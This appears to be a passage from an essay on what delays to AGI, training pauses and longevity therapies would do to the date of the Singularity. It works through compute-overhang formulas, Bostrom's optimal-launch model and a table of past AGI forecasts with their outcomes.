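∫ k₀eᶜᵗ dt (from s to T) = ∫ dA / Aʳ (from the starting capability to superintelligence)

The right-hand side is a fixed amount of research, whatever the date. Starting a day late loses a day of research at the pace k(s). Making up the loss at the end takes only k(s)/k(T) of a day, because research is faster by then. If takeoff lasts W years, the sensitivity of superintelligence to a short delay in AGI is therefore

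dT/ds = k(s)/k(T) = e^(−cW)

The feedback strength r has dropped out, so it matters only through its effect on W.

If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of AI chip sales, and has an exponent of 0.5, so that quadrupling it doubles the pace of research, then c is 0.5 × ln 2.5, or about 0.46. The sensitivity is 0.89 for a three-month takeoff, 0.63 for one year and 0.25 for three years. It is lower for slower takeoffs because chip growth has more time to make up for the late start.

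The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, derives the exact delay to the end date for a start that is D years late:

(1/c) × ln[1 + (e^(cD) − 1)e^(−cW)]

The table applies this formula with c at 0.46. Each cell gives the delay to superintelligence, followed by the new length of the takeoff.

| Takeoff if AGI is on time | AGI 1 year late | AGI 5 years late | AGI 10 years late |
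|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.9 years (2 months) | 4.8 years (10 days) | 9.8 years (1 day) |
| 1 year | 0.7 years (8 months) | 4.1 years (6 weeks) | 9.0 years (5 days) |
| 3 years | 0.3 years (2.3 years) | 2.6 years (7 months) | 7.1 years (3 weeks) |

Superintelligence can't arrive before the AGI that builds it, so an overhang can't save more time than the takeoff would otherwise have lasted. If the takeoff would have taken three years and AGI is ten years late, superintelligence is at least seven years late. The shortest takeoffs in the table are also hard to believe, because training a new model takes months. If that limits how short a takeoff can be, the overhang saves less time than the table shows.

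The results depend heavily on the exponent. For a three-year takeoff, the sensitivity is 0.15 if the exponent is 0.7 and 0.58 if it is 0.2. If Sandberg was right that research doesn't scale well with the number of researchers, the exponent should be low, and more of any delay in AGI would carry over to the date of the singularity.

The calculation also assumes that chips keep accumulating on schedule. If their number stops growing before AGI arrives, k is the same at the start and end of takeoff, and the sensitivity is 1. If growth stops partway through takeoff, only the growth up to that point lowers the sensitivity. If AGI is late because the chips are late, the whole schedule for k is delayed by the same amount, so there is no overhang and the sensitivity is again 1.

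### Why early forecasts come with fast takeoffs

In the AI Futures Model, takeoff tends to be faster when AGI arrives early, which looks like the opposite result. In 17% of all simulations, each doubling of research speed takes less than about 70% as long as the one before, even if only the AI's research taste improves. This pattern occurs in 35% of the simulations that reach the Superhuman Coder milestone in 2027. The AI Futures Project explains that some parameters increase the effect of automation both before and after that milestone, and that the forecasters assumed an AI whose coding improves quickly will probably also improve quickly in research taste.

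These percentages can't be used to detect an overhang because they exclude extra chips by design. But even a model that included a strong overhang could produce the same correlation. Simulations with a late AGI are usually ones where AI research is hard to automate, and postponing AGI within a simulation doesn't change that difficulty. Similarly, people who run the first half of a marathon slowly usually run the second half slowly too, but making a runner rest at the halfway mark wouldn't necessarily slow the second half.

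Suppose research is either easy or hard to automate, and chips grow 2.5-fold a year in both cases.

| | Easy to automate | Hard to automate |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | 2030 | 2038 |
| Takeoff | 1 year | 4 years |
| Superintelligence | 2031 | 2042 |
| Takeoff if AGI is postponed by 2 years | 5 months | 2.5 years |
| Superintelligence if AGI is postponed by 2 years | mid-2032 | mid-2042 |

The later AGI has the slower takeoff, even though many more chips are available. But postponing AGI shortens the takeoff in both columns. A forecaster who learns in 2031 that AGI hasn't arrived should expect a slower takeoff if the research is proving hard, and a faster one if the only cause is government delay. Kokotajlo himself doubted whether the model's correlation was right and wanted to think about it more.

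### Pausing training while chips accumulate

A pause in training is the clearest case of postponing AGI without making the research harder. In Gan's scenario, takeoff lasts 18 months without a pause, computing power doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of computing power. A 12-month pause at the start delays the end of takeoff by only 5.2 months, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and shortens the takeoff itself to about 11 months. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, the delay is 6.7 months. A 12-month pause with three months of takeoff left would delay the end by almost 11 months, because the added computing power would have little time to make up the loss.

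What happens to the chips matters more if the pause is longer. The next table shows the effect of a five-year pause before an 18-month takeoff, assuming computing power returns to 2.5-fold annual growth after the pause.

| Computing power during the pause | Takeoff afterwards | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.5-fold a year | 2.5 months | 3.7 years |
| Grows 1.6-fold a year | 7 months | 4.1 years |
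| Doesn't grow | 18 months | 5.0 years |
| Falls by half | 23 months | 5.4 years |

Even with unrestricted chip growth, the pause delays superintelligence by most of the pause's length, but it also shortens the takeoff from 18 months to ten weeks. *Cruxes for overhang* argues that time is most valuable for safety near the end, when researchers can study very capable models and governments can see what they are dealing with. By that standard, a pause that lets chips accumulate adds years when people know less but removes more valuable months near the end. If the chip supply is frozen too, the takeoff still lasts 18 months.

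Limiting how the accumulated chips are used could also keep the takeoff slow. In Gan's scenario, a company that starts a year late has four times as many chips. It could follow the original path exactly, a year behind, by giving capability research an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It would then reach the end 12 months late instead of 5.2. However, the company would have to accept that limit despite owning enough chips to go much faster.

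Gan also finds that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by almost five percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the takeoff that follows is faster and spends less time at each dangerous level of capability. This assumes that moving to a more capable model is equally risky however quickly developers do it, whereas people who worry about overhangs think the speed itself is dangerous.

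Accumulating chips can also make a pause harder to maintain. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, halt development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. In his main example, a country six months behind would at first need 12 months to catch up in secret with a leader that had stopped. After two years of chip growth, it would need less than six months. The leader would have less time to respond to cheating, so both sides would need more monitoring. After about 19 months, the monitoring would cost more than the agreement was worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 32 months, still well short of Plan A's five years. Gan chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism, so the exact months mean little. But the model implies that an agreement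 to stop training would last longer if it also restricted chips.

### Would progress really catch up?

When governments lift a pause, companies might jump back up to an underlying curve that kept rising in the meantime, or progress might resume at its old rate and never make up the lost time. AI Impacts expects something in between, and suggests asking how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if somebody had trained it with the same computing power in 2018. If it would have been much weaker, companies learn a lot from building each generation, and chips alone won't let them skip the ones they missed.

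There is little historical evidence that a delayed technology fully catches up with its old trend. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which an outside event stopped progress and faster growth followed. Only the land speed record came close. The Second World War interrupted record attempts in 1939, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Significant progress resumed only in 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years but did not quite reach the old trend.

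Jet engines could improve without racing cars, which were a negligible part of their market, but AI is a major part of the market for the chips it uses, and a pause would presumably reduce spending on them. AI Impacts also points out that temporary bans tend to last or to leave restrictions behind. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences halted experiments with recombinant DNA. Strict guidelines replaced the ban after a conference the next year, and the rules are still tighter than before the ban. A ban can also drive away investors, who might return quickly, and skilled people, who might not. In the LessWrong discussion of the same article, a commenter expected that if governments relaxed safety rules for nuclear power, the industry would grow slowly while it rebuilt its workforce and factories, then partly catch up.

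The search excluded stalls caused by the technology itself because they are weak evidence about the effects of a policy, but they are the closer comparison for AGI delayed by software. Fibre-optic cables stalled in this way and then improved so fast that they returned to the old trend. This fits Shulman and Sandberg's prediction but not their explanation, because nobody had been stockpiling an input. Engineers needed three improvements to work at the same time, so the next generation of cable came late and brought a large gain.

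The main dispute about a pause in AI is whether the inputs to AI progress would keep growing. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that nearly all of them would slow down: chip research, chip production, algorithms, supporting software, and the number of people entering the field. Some of that work has to happen in sequence, so companies couldn't do it all at once when the pause ended. Critics in the comments answered that a realistic pause would limit only the largest training runs, so companies would still want chips to run existing models and researchers would still improve algorithms. One commenter estimated that after three years, a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing power, and that better algorithms and bigger budgets would raise the total gain to about 32,000-fold.

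The hardware part of that estimate is much too high. At the 49% a year that Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025, the same money would buy only 3.3 times as much computing power after three years. At the faster recent rate, about a doubling each year, it would buy eight times as much. But the commenters are probably right about a narrow pause. Companies didn't have enough chips to serve their existing customers in 2026, so a limit on training wouldn't have left the chip factories without buyers.

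A long pause or a long unplanned stall in AI progress would leave a smaller overhang than today's growth rate suggests, so a late singularity would be less sharp than Shulman and Sandberg describe. *Cruxes for overhang* notes that AI progress brings in revenue, investment and talent, which drive more progress. If models stopped improving for a decade, investors would have much less reason to keep buying 2.5 times as many chips each year.

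The reduction would take time to appear, because companies commit to large projects years in advance. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives lead times of about two years for a major upgrade to a chip factory and four to five years for Meta's Hyperion data centre. Projects already under construction would probably continue through a one-year pause, so the overhang could grow at nearly its full rate and make up part of the lost time. In a ten-year pause, most of the chips would depend on investment decisions made after training had stopped.

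## Longevity therapies

Whether a setback to life extension is also a setback to AI, or the reverse, depends on how the two are connected. It can look like one because so many accounts of the future include both.

| How longevity therapies could relate to the Singularity | Effect on its date if the therapies are late |
|---|---|
| They help cause it, by keeping researchers at work for longer | A small delay |
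| They result from it | None |
| They are part of its definition | A delay, if they are the last part to arrive |
| They decide who lives to see it | None, but fewer people now alive reach it |

Defining the Singularity as the time when people stop dying of old age makes its date depend on when longevity therapies arrive. Few authors define it this way, and even Kurzweil's 2045 calculation leaves out life extension.

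### Longevity escape velocity

Suppose somebody has 10 years left to live, and medical progress adds 0.3 years to that for every year that passes. After one year they have 9.3 years left, and they die after 10 / (1 − 0.3), or about 14 years. If the gain is 0.5 years per year, they live another 20 years, and if it is 0.9, another 100. At a gain of 1, which is called longevity escape velocity, their remaining time stops shrinking.

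The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, made the idea more exact by using death rates. At the ages when most people die, the risk of dying within the year is about 10% higher for each extra year of age. If medicine cut the risk at every age by about 10% a year, people's risk would stay about the same as they grew older. For example, a 60-year-old with a 1% risk of dying this year would have a risk of about 6.7% at 80 if medicine did not improve, 4.5% if death rates at each age fell by 2% a year, and slightly under 1% if they fell by 10% a year.

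Escape velocity does not make people immortal, since someone with a constant 1% annual risk of death lives another 100 years on average. It is also very demanding, because death rates at every age must fall by 10% a year indefinitely, halving about every six and a half years.

De Grey thought this possible because the first therapies would only have to keep people alive until scientists developed better ones. If the first therapies lengthened healthy life by 30%, the first people to benefit would gain about 20 years. He proposed repairing the molecular and cellular damage that builds up with age, rather than merely slowing its build-up, and argued that researchers could keep extending this approach without new conceptual breakthroughs. Small differences in age would then greatly affect how long people lived. He estimated that if death rates fell by 10% a year from some date onwards, the first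 person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

Kurzweil told Science Friday that people currently get back about four months of life for each year they use up, and that they will get back a full year somewhere between 2029 and 2035. If the gain rises steadily from four months to twelve, a person loses four months of remaining life per year on average along the way. Somebody with 10 years left would therefore reach escape velocity if it came at any time in the next 30 years. If the gain stayed at four months, they would die after 15. (Both sums treat an average life expectancy as if it were a fixed allowance, which it isn't.)

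Kurzweil's goal is not to die at all, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Could AI extend your life indefinitely?* (2025). He is 78, and an average American man of that age has a little under 10 years left. If he has 10 years left and gains 0.3 years of life expectancy per year, he would live until early 2041. To reach 2045, he would need to gain an average of about 0.45 years per year. *Lifetime and world-time in accelerated medicine*, an essay on how people come to terms with mortality, describes prolonging one's own life as a strategy for reaching the next stage of science, and gives Kurzweil's many pills as an example. The strategy affects who lives to see the Singularity but not its date, though some people suspect that the hope of seeing it influences the dates forecasters choose.

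### Longer careers

Therapies could still help cause the Singularity by giving researchers more working years. Suppose researchers work for 40 years, their number has been constant until now, and a therapy lets everyone work 20 years longer. The workforce grows by half, but this takes 20 years because the people who put off retirement add only a fortieth of the original workforce each year.

With the exponent of 0.2 on labour from Kwa's model, 50% more researchers would do only about 8% more research. The exponent might be 0.7 in fields where equipment matters less. The table shows how much earlier the Singularity would come if longer careers were the only change, assuming it would come in 2045 without therapies.

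| Therapies available from | Labour exponent 0.2 | Labour exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 4 months earlier | 14 months earlier |
| 2042 | about a week earlier | 4 weeks earlier |

A ten-year delay to the therapies would postpone the Singularity by about four months in one case and thirteen in the other, a sensitivity of 0.03 to 0.11. Both estimates are too high for AI because it is a young field. If a field has grown by 10% a year for 40 years, only about 0.2% of its researchers reach retirement each year, compared with 2.5% in a field of constant size. If AI takes over most of the research in the 2030s, the length of human careers will hardly matter.

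Longer careers would matter more if AI proved very hard to build. With an exponent of 0.7, research that would have taken 100 years would take about 78. So the case for longevity as a cause of the Singularity is strongest if the near-term hypothesis is wrong.

Experience might make a researcher's extra years more valuable than this arithmetic suggests, but older researchers can also hold a field back. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined areas of the life sciences after a leading researcher died early. The researcher's collaborators published less in the area, while outsiders published more, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. If eminent scientists stayed in charge for an extra 20 years, some of those papers might come 20 years late. It is unclear whether the effect is as strong in AI, where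 newcomers can start companies instead of waiting for senior people to make room.

De Grey expected another economic effect to begin before any human therapy existed. Once scientists had clearly rejuvenated middle-aged mice, he thought, people would spend more on medical care and avoid dangerous but necessary jobs, which could severely destabilise the world economy. That might reduce investment in AI, so the success of longevity research could delay AI and therefore the Singularity.

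### How much AI could speed up medicine

Longevity therapies depend much more on AI than AI depends on them. Kurzweil expects AI to make biology more like computing, with researchers screening huge numbers of possible treatments in simulation instead of testing a few in a laboratory. Amodei makes a similar case in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead!* describes the essay's central idea as a century of scientific progress compressed into a decade. Amodei lists a doubling of the human lifespan, to about 150 years, as one possible result, and says this might let many people now alive reach escape velocity.

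Testing a treatment can take much longer than designing it, as one of Kurzweil's own examples shows. He points out that Moderna designed its Covid vaccine in two days, so if AI had designed it instantly, people would have received it only two days sooner. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months after Moderna designed it, following a trial with about 30,000 participants, and that was exceptionally fast.

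Medicines for ageing are harder to test because people age slowly. A hypothetical trial enrols 10,000 people aged about 70 and treats half of them. Each participant has a 2% risk of dying in the first year, and without treatment that risk rises by 10% a year. The table shows how long the trial must run to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths.

| What the treatment does | Length of the trial |
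|---|---|
| Halves the risk of dying at once | 5 months |
| Halves the speed of ageing | 6 years |
| Cuts the risk of dying by a tenth | 10 years |

A trial of a powerful treatment that repairs existing damage could show a benefit quickly, which supports the optimists. A trial of an equally powerful treatment that slows ageing takes years to show one, because treated and untreated people start with the same risk and the difference grows gradually. Neither trial could show that the treatment is safe for 50 years.

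Researchers could save time by measuring ageing directly, for example from chemical marks on DNA that change with age. But a treatment might alter these marks without extending life, and researchers can only find out by tracking how long people live. Amodei suggests that a reliable measure of ageing may be the most important thing the field lacks. An AI that found one would shorten later trials, although researchers would still have to check the measure against deaths.

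Suppose that human scientists need 20 more years to discover a good therapy, that AI would make the remaining discovery work ten times faster, and that trials take eight years whoever designs the drug. If the AI is available now, the therapy arrives in 10 years. If the AI comes 10 years late, scientists have done half of the discovery work by then, the rest takes a year, and the therapy arrives in 19 years. Each year of delay in the AI therefore delays the therapy by 0.9 years, a sensitivity of 0.9. Slow trials delay the therapy by eight years but barely reduce its dependence on AI.

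### Where the science stands

Kurzweil's most recent forecast, reported by Ynetnews in 2026, puts longevity escape velocity at around 2032. In Fortune, he put it at around 2030 for "the most diligent and informed people" and predicted that medical nanorobots would largely overcome disease and ageing by the end of the 2030s. He therefore expects escape velocity more than a decade before the Singularity. If he is right, escape velocity will result from AI but not from the Singularity itself.

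National statistics show no sign that longevity escape velocity is approaching. *Healthy Long-Lived Human Beings*, a 2022 review, puts American life expectancy at about 45 years in 1900 and 77 recently, a gain of roughly three months per year. Growth has slowed from about 0.3% a year to about 0.05%, or two weeks per year. These figures measure life expectancy at birth, whereas escape velocity concerns the years a living person has left. Progress for older people was slower than the figures suggest, because much of the twentieth-century gain came from saving infants and children. The data offer little support for Kurzweil's estimate that we now gain four months per year.

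The most thorough recent analysis is *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (2024), by S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues. They studied deaths between 1990 and 2019 in the United States, Hong Kong and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, including Japan, Switzerland and South Korea. They found that gains in life expectancy had slowed overall since 1990, and concluded that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100.

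The slowdown follows from how the risk of dying rises with age. If that risk rises by 10% a year, halving it at every age gives a 70-year-old roughly the risk a 63-year-old had before, and adds about seven years of life. Adding another seven years requires halving the risk again. When infectious diseases killed many children, a single vaccine could add decades to a life. Now most deaths come in old age from several diseases at once, and a person who survives one soon faces another.

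People who expect radical life extension can accept all of this, because Olshansky and colleagues conclude only that it is implausible unless medicine can markedly slow ageing itself. No treatment in use between 1990 and 2019 did that, so the data can't show what would happen if one did. The biologist Steven Austad has held the more hopeful view for years, and in 2000 he bet Olshansky that somebody then alive would live to 150. The figures do count against Kurzweil's claim that people are already a third of the way to escape velocity, so reaching it in 2032 would be a sudden break with the trend.

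The evidence in animals is better, and *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* lists some of it. Silencing one gene in the insulin-signalling pathway nearly doubled the lifespan of a species of worm. Researchers have also extended animals' lives by removing senescent cells, which no longer work normally and inflame the tissue around them, and by partly resetting the chemical marks that control which genes a cell uses. But short-lived animals may have more to gain than people do. De Grey himself argued that drugs that mimic a low-calorie diet would add about the same number of years in people as in mice, not the same percentage.

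He also proposed testing whether rejuvenation works by treating healthy mice of a long-lived strain at two thirds of their normal lifespan and tripling the time they have left. In 2004 he gave this a high probability of happening within ten years if the work received perhaps $100 million a year. He never had a budget of that size, and nobody has produced such mice.

Human trials have begun, but they are small and mostly aim at particular diseases:

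- In January 2026, Life Biosciences received permission from American regulators for the first human trial of partial cellular reprogramming. It delivers three genes to the eyes of people with damaged optic nerves and mainly tests safety.
- Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target and design a drug for a lung-scarring disease. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, lung capacity rose slightly at the highest dose and fell with a placebo.
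- A 48-week trial of rapamycin, a drug that makes mice live longer, found in 2025 that low doses were fairly safe in healthy older people but did not reduce their abdominal fat, the main outcome.

None of these trials can show whether anybody will live longer. Insilico's drug also illustrates what AI has changed so far. The company took about 18 months to go from target to candidate drug, and it published the results of that one small trial more than four years later.

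### Bostrom's model of when to launch

In the cases considered so far, the late arrival of longevity therapies hardly changes the Singularity's date. It could matter much more by changing how much risk people will accept to reach the Singularity sooner. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when to launch superintelligence, given that launching it might kill everyone and not launching it would leave everyone to die of the usual causes, which now kill about 170,000 people a day. He compares the choice to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

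The model counts only the interests of people who are already alive. They have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which corresponds to 1,400 more years. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching gives people a longer expected life whenever

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

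which is true for any risk below 97%. The threshold comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, it would be 33%.

People can also wait while researchers make the launch safer. Bostrom assumes that the risk starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed percentage each year, while people die at the ordinary rate. If r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, m₀ the annual death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after it, the best time to wait is

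(1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is negative, it is best to launch at once. A case near the borderline, where the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, shows why. Waiting a year raises the chance of survival from 80% to 82%, an improvement of one part in forty, but about one person in forty dies during that year. The two effects nearly balance, so the best wait is only eight months. Some of Bostrom's other results are below.

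| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits come when the risk is high and safety improves slowly but steadily. If safety hardly improves, waiting does little good, and if it improves very fast, a short wait is enough.

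Other assumptions change these numbers a lot. When Bostrom values each future year of life 3% less than the year before, distant centuries count for little, and the best wait at 50% risk and 1% yearly progress rises from zero to 29 years. If he also assumes that life after the launch is twice as good, the best wait falls back to zero.

In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once developers have a finished system to study, then slows as they use up the easy improvements. The best plan is often what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment.

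The model applies the new death rate to everyone on launch day, which ignores the time that medical trials take. In the case where the best wait is eight months, a ten-year delay between the launch and the therapies would raise it to about nine. The delay has little effect on the best launch date because it follows the launch whenever that happens.

### Objections to the model

Most critics object to counting only people who are now alive. If people who might have lived later also count, extinction would be a far greater loss than eight billion shortened lives, and Bostrom himself argued in earlier work that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction. Haggstrom thinks most people would reject a serious chance of extinction in exchange for a thousand-year life, because they care about more than how long they live. He also objects that Bostrom doesn't discuss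 consent in the paper, and argues that nobody should launch superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

Bostrom answered similar complaints in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said he would not endorse this viewpoint as the whole of ethics, but that it might be part of a more plausible view and so is worth working out. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but a weaker one of the paper's surgery analogy, which a reader could easily take as a verdict on the whole question.

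One commenter measured how much the viewpoint matters by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the acceptable wait rises from eight months to eleven years, and people can still expect to live for about 1,000 years. Waiting several years past the model's best date reduces people's expected gain only slightly, so even a modest concern for future people is enough to change the answer.

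Another commenter complained that Bostrom treats medical progress without superintelligence as a side case and never estimates how likely it is to save people within the next 20 to 40 years. Others raised cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. If it works, people who die during a delay might still be saved. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would make a later launch better for existing people, but noted that very few people sign up for cryonics and that longevity research has been slow.

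### Earlier therapies as a reason to wait

In the model, people want superintelligence soon because they are dying. Bostrom's formula shows the effect of a lower death rate. The table assumes a risk that falls by 10% a year and varies only the number of years people have left without superintelligence.

| Years left without superintelligence | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no wait | no wait | 4 months |
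| 40 | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 80 | no wait | 6.6 years | 15.3 years |
| 200 | 2.4 years | 15.6 years | 24.3 years |

If longevity therapies doubled people's remaining lives from 40 years to 80, the best launch date at a 20% risk would move almost six years later. The therapies would not have to be in use yet, because, as Bostrom points out, people's expected lives lengthen as soon as they can foresee the treatment. He suggests that if people became confident that medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch AGI in 50 years, since most of them could still expect to be alive.

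In this account, early longevity therapies postpone the Singularity because they give people time to be careful. People with centuries ahead of them also have more to lose from a launch that goes wrong. Late therapies leave people in more of a hurry and so bring the Singularity forward, contrary to the usual assumption.

In Bostrom's more detailed model, the effect is smaller. Suppose AGI is available now with a 50% risk, and ordinary death rates suddenly fall to the level he expects after a successful launch. With future years discounted at 3%, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3 years. At a 20% risk, the best pause stays at 1.3 years, because researchers make the easiest safety improvements early and waiting for the rest isn't worth it.

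The table also shows why people would disagree about the date. At a 50% risk, somebody with 10 years left to live should want to launch within months, and somebody with 80 years left should want to wait 15 years. Therapies that worked best in old people would narrow this gap by lengthening the shortest remaining lives. Therapies that only the rich could afford would leave everyone else with the same reason to hurry as before.

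All of this assumes that somebody can choose the date and weighs these reasons when choosing it. Bostrom doubts that anyone can do much about when AGI arrives, since that depends largely on technical difficulty and competition, but he thinks company leaders or governments may have a real choice about how long to pause before deploying it. Longevity therapies could affect that choice only if they were available, or at least clearly on the way, by then. They almost certainly won't be if AGI comes around 2030, but they might be if it takes several more decades, so they are most likely to delay the Singularity if AGI is already late.

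## What a missed date says about the hypothesis

Most of the delays considered so far would postpone the Singularity without ruling it out, which invites the old complaint that its date can always be moved. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, attended a conference of people looking forward to the Singularity that Kurzweil predicted for 2045, and predicted in Scientific American's *In the Year 9595* that "we are 10 years away ... and always will be." If believers answer each failed date by naming a later one, no observation can show that they are wrong, and we learn nothing about the world from their claim.

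Whether the complaint is fair depends on how supporters state the claim. Nobody can refute "the Singularity will happen eventually" by waiting. Waiting can refute the near-term hypothesis, which allows a few decades at most, but only if supporters count the decades from a fixed year. If they restart the count each year, "within 25 years" can't turn out false the way "by 2045" can.

### The record of predictions

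AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* collects forecasts that came with substantial reasoning. The table shows some of them and their status as of December 2026. Most give dates for human-level AI, not the Singularity.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Main basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good | 1970 | 1993, give or take a decade | cheap electronics and the number of neurons in a brain | missed |
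| David Waltz | 1988 | about 2037 | hardware, plus twenty years for the rest | open |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | hardware trends | four years left |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 1996 | 2021 | hardware trends and self-improving hardware | missed |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | 2029 | hardware trends and growing knowledge of the brain | open |
| Peter Voss | 2007 | by 2017, probably by 2012 | shortcuts that other researchers had overlooked | missed |
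| Shane Legg | 2009 | 2028 | progress in neuroscience and AI | open |

Some forecasters moved their dates and others didn't. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected human-level AI by 2010, 22 years away. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040, 41 years away. The AI Futures Project notes that Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has since 2001 given even odds of human-level AI by 2028. He could be plainly wrong in two years, and Shermer should want forecasters to make predictions that can be tested this way.

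When Yudkowsky predicted a date for the singularity in 1996, he assumed that machines would take over the design of computers. They had not done so by 2021, so the miss tested only his estimate of when self-improvement would start. The other missed dates in the table likewise tested predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, not what would follow it.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) gathered 95 predictions and found that forecasters most often put AI 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong had heard that the usual figure was 20 to 30 years, long enough for forecasters to take the credit and retire before the date came. In his post *AI timeline predictions*, he explained that this had seemed longer than necessary, because people check so few predictions that a forecaster only has to wait for them to forget.

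Armstrong and Sotala (2012) also reported that experts' predictions resembled everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed, so it isn't evidence that experts know no more than other people. Their collection of predictions also over-represents people who had a date to announce. It appears to count an entire 1970s survey of computer scientists as one prediction, although most of them did not expect human-level AI by 2014.

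Shermer was especially suspicious of prophets who expect the biggest event in history within their own lifetimes. The "Maes-Garreau law", named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, makes the more specific claim that forecasters choose dates just early enough that they will live to see them. Armstrong and Sotala compared each predicted date with the date when the forecaster could expect to die. If the law were true, the predictions would cluster shortly before death, but they didn't. A habit of saying "about 20 years" is a different fault, because it would lead forecasters aged 30 and 75 to name the same year, though only the younger could expect to see it.

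Sceptics make dated predictions too. In the same column, Shermer put human-level AI centuries away. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most people had expected too little. The public and the superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. Only AI company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly, as what they expected in six months took between six and 18 months. These forecasts were about what AI would soon be able to do, so they don't show who is right about the Singularity, but the recent errors have mostly been underestimates rather than the overestimates Shermer mocked.

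### One group's revisions

The AI Futures Project has published its changes of mind in unusual detail. The rows below use different milestones, so their dates aren't directly comparable.

| When | Forecast | Main cause of the change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | full coding automation 3 to 5 years later in the model | corrections to the model |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder about 1.5 years earlier: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | faster progress in coding |
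| August 2026 | Automated Coder slightly earlier: November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2030 (Lifland) | two new methods that gave similar dates |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic |

The AI Futures Project defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. When its scenario *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but his median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, was already 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested treating the story as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile for speed. Kokotajlo's median then moved to the end of 2030, a delay of about two and a half years, compared with five in some comparisons of the models. Newspapers reported the December change as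 a retreat from a confident forecast of 2027, but several of them had compared the old most likely year with the new median, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

The forecasters said that improvements to the model had changed their views more than new evidence had. Correcting a mistake in a forecast can move its date by years without adding any evidence about whether AI can speed up its own development.

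In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantities they had predicted were changing at about 65% of the expected pace. They had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above their prediction of $18 billion. If everything continued at 65% of the expected pace, the rise to superintelligence that the AI 2027 scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

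The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the average hid the most important figure. By the group's own estimate, the extra speed that AI gave to research was only 17% of the predicted amount, and the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centres. A member of the group replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. The objection was a good one, because an intelligence explosion depends on faster research in a way that it doesn't depend on revenue.

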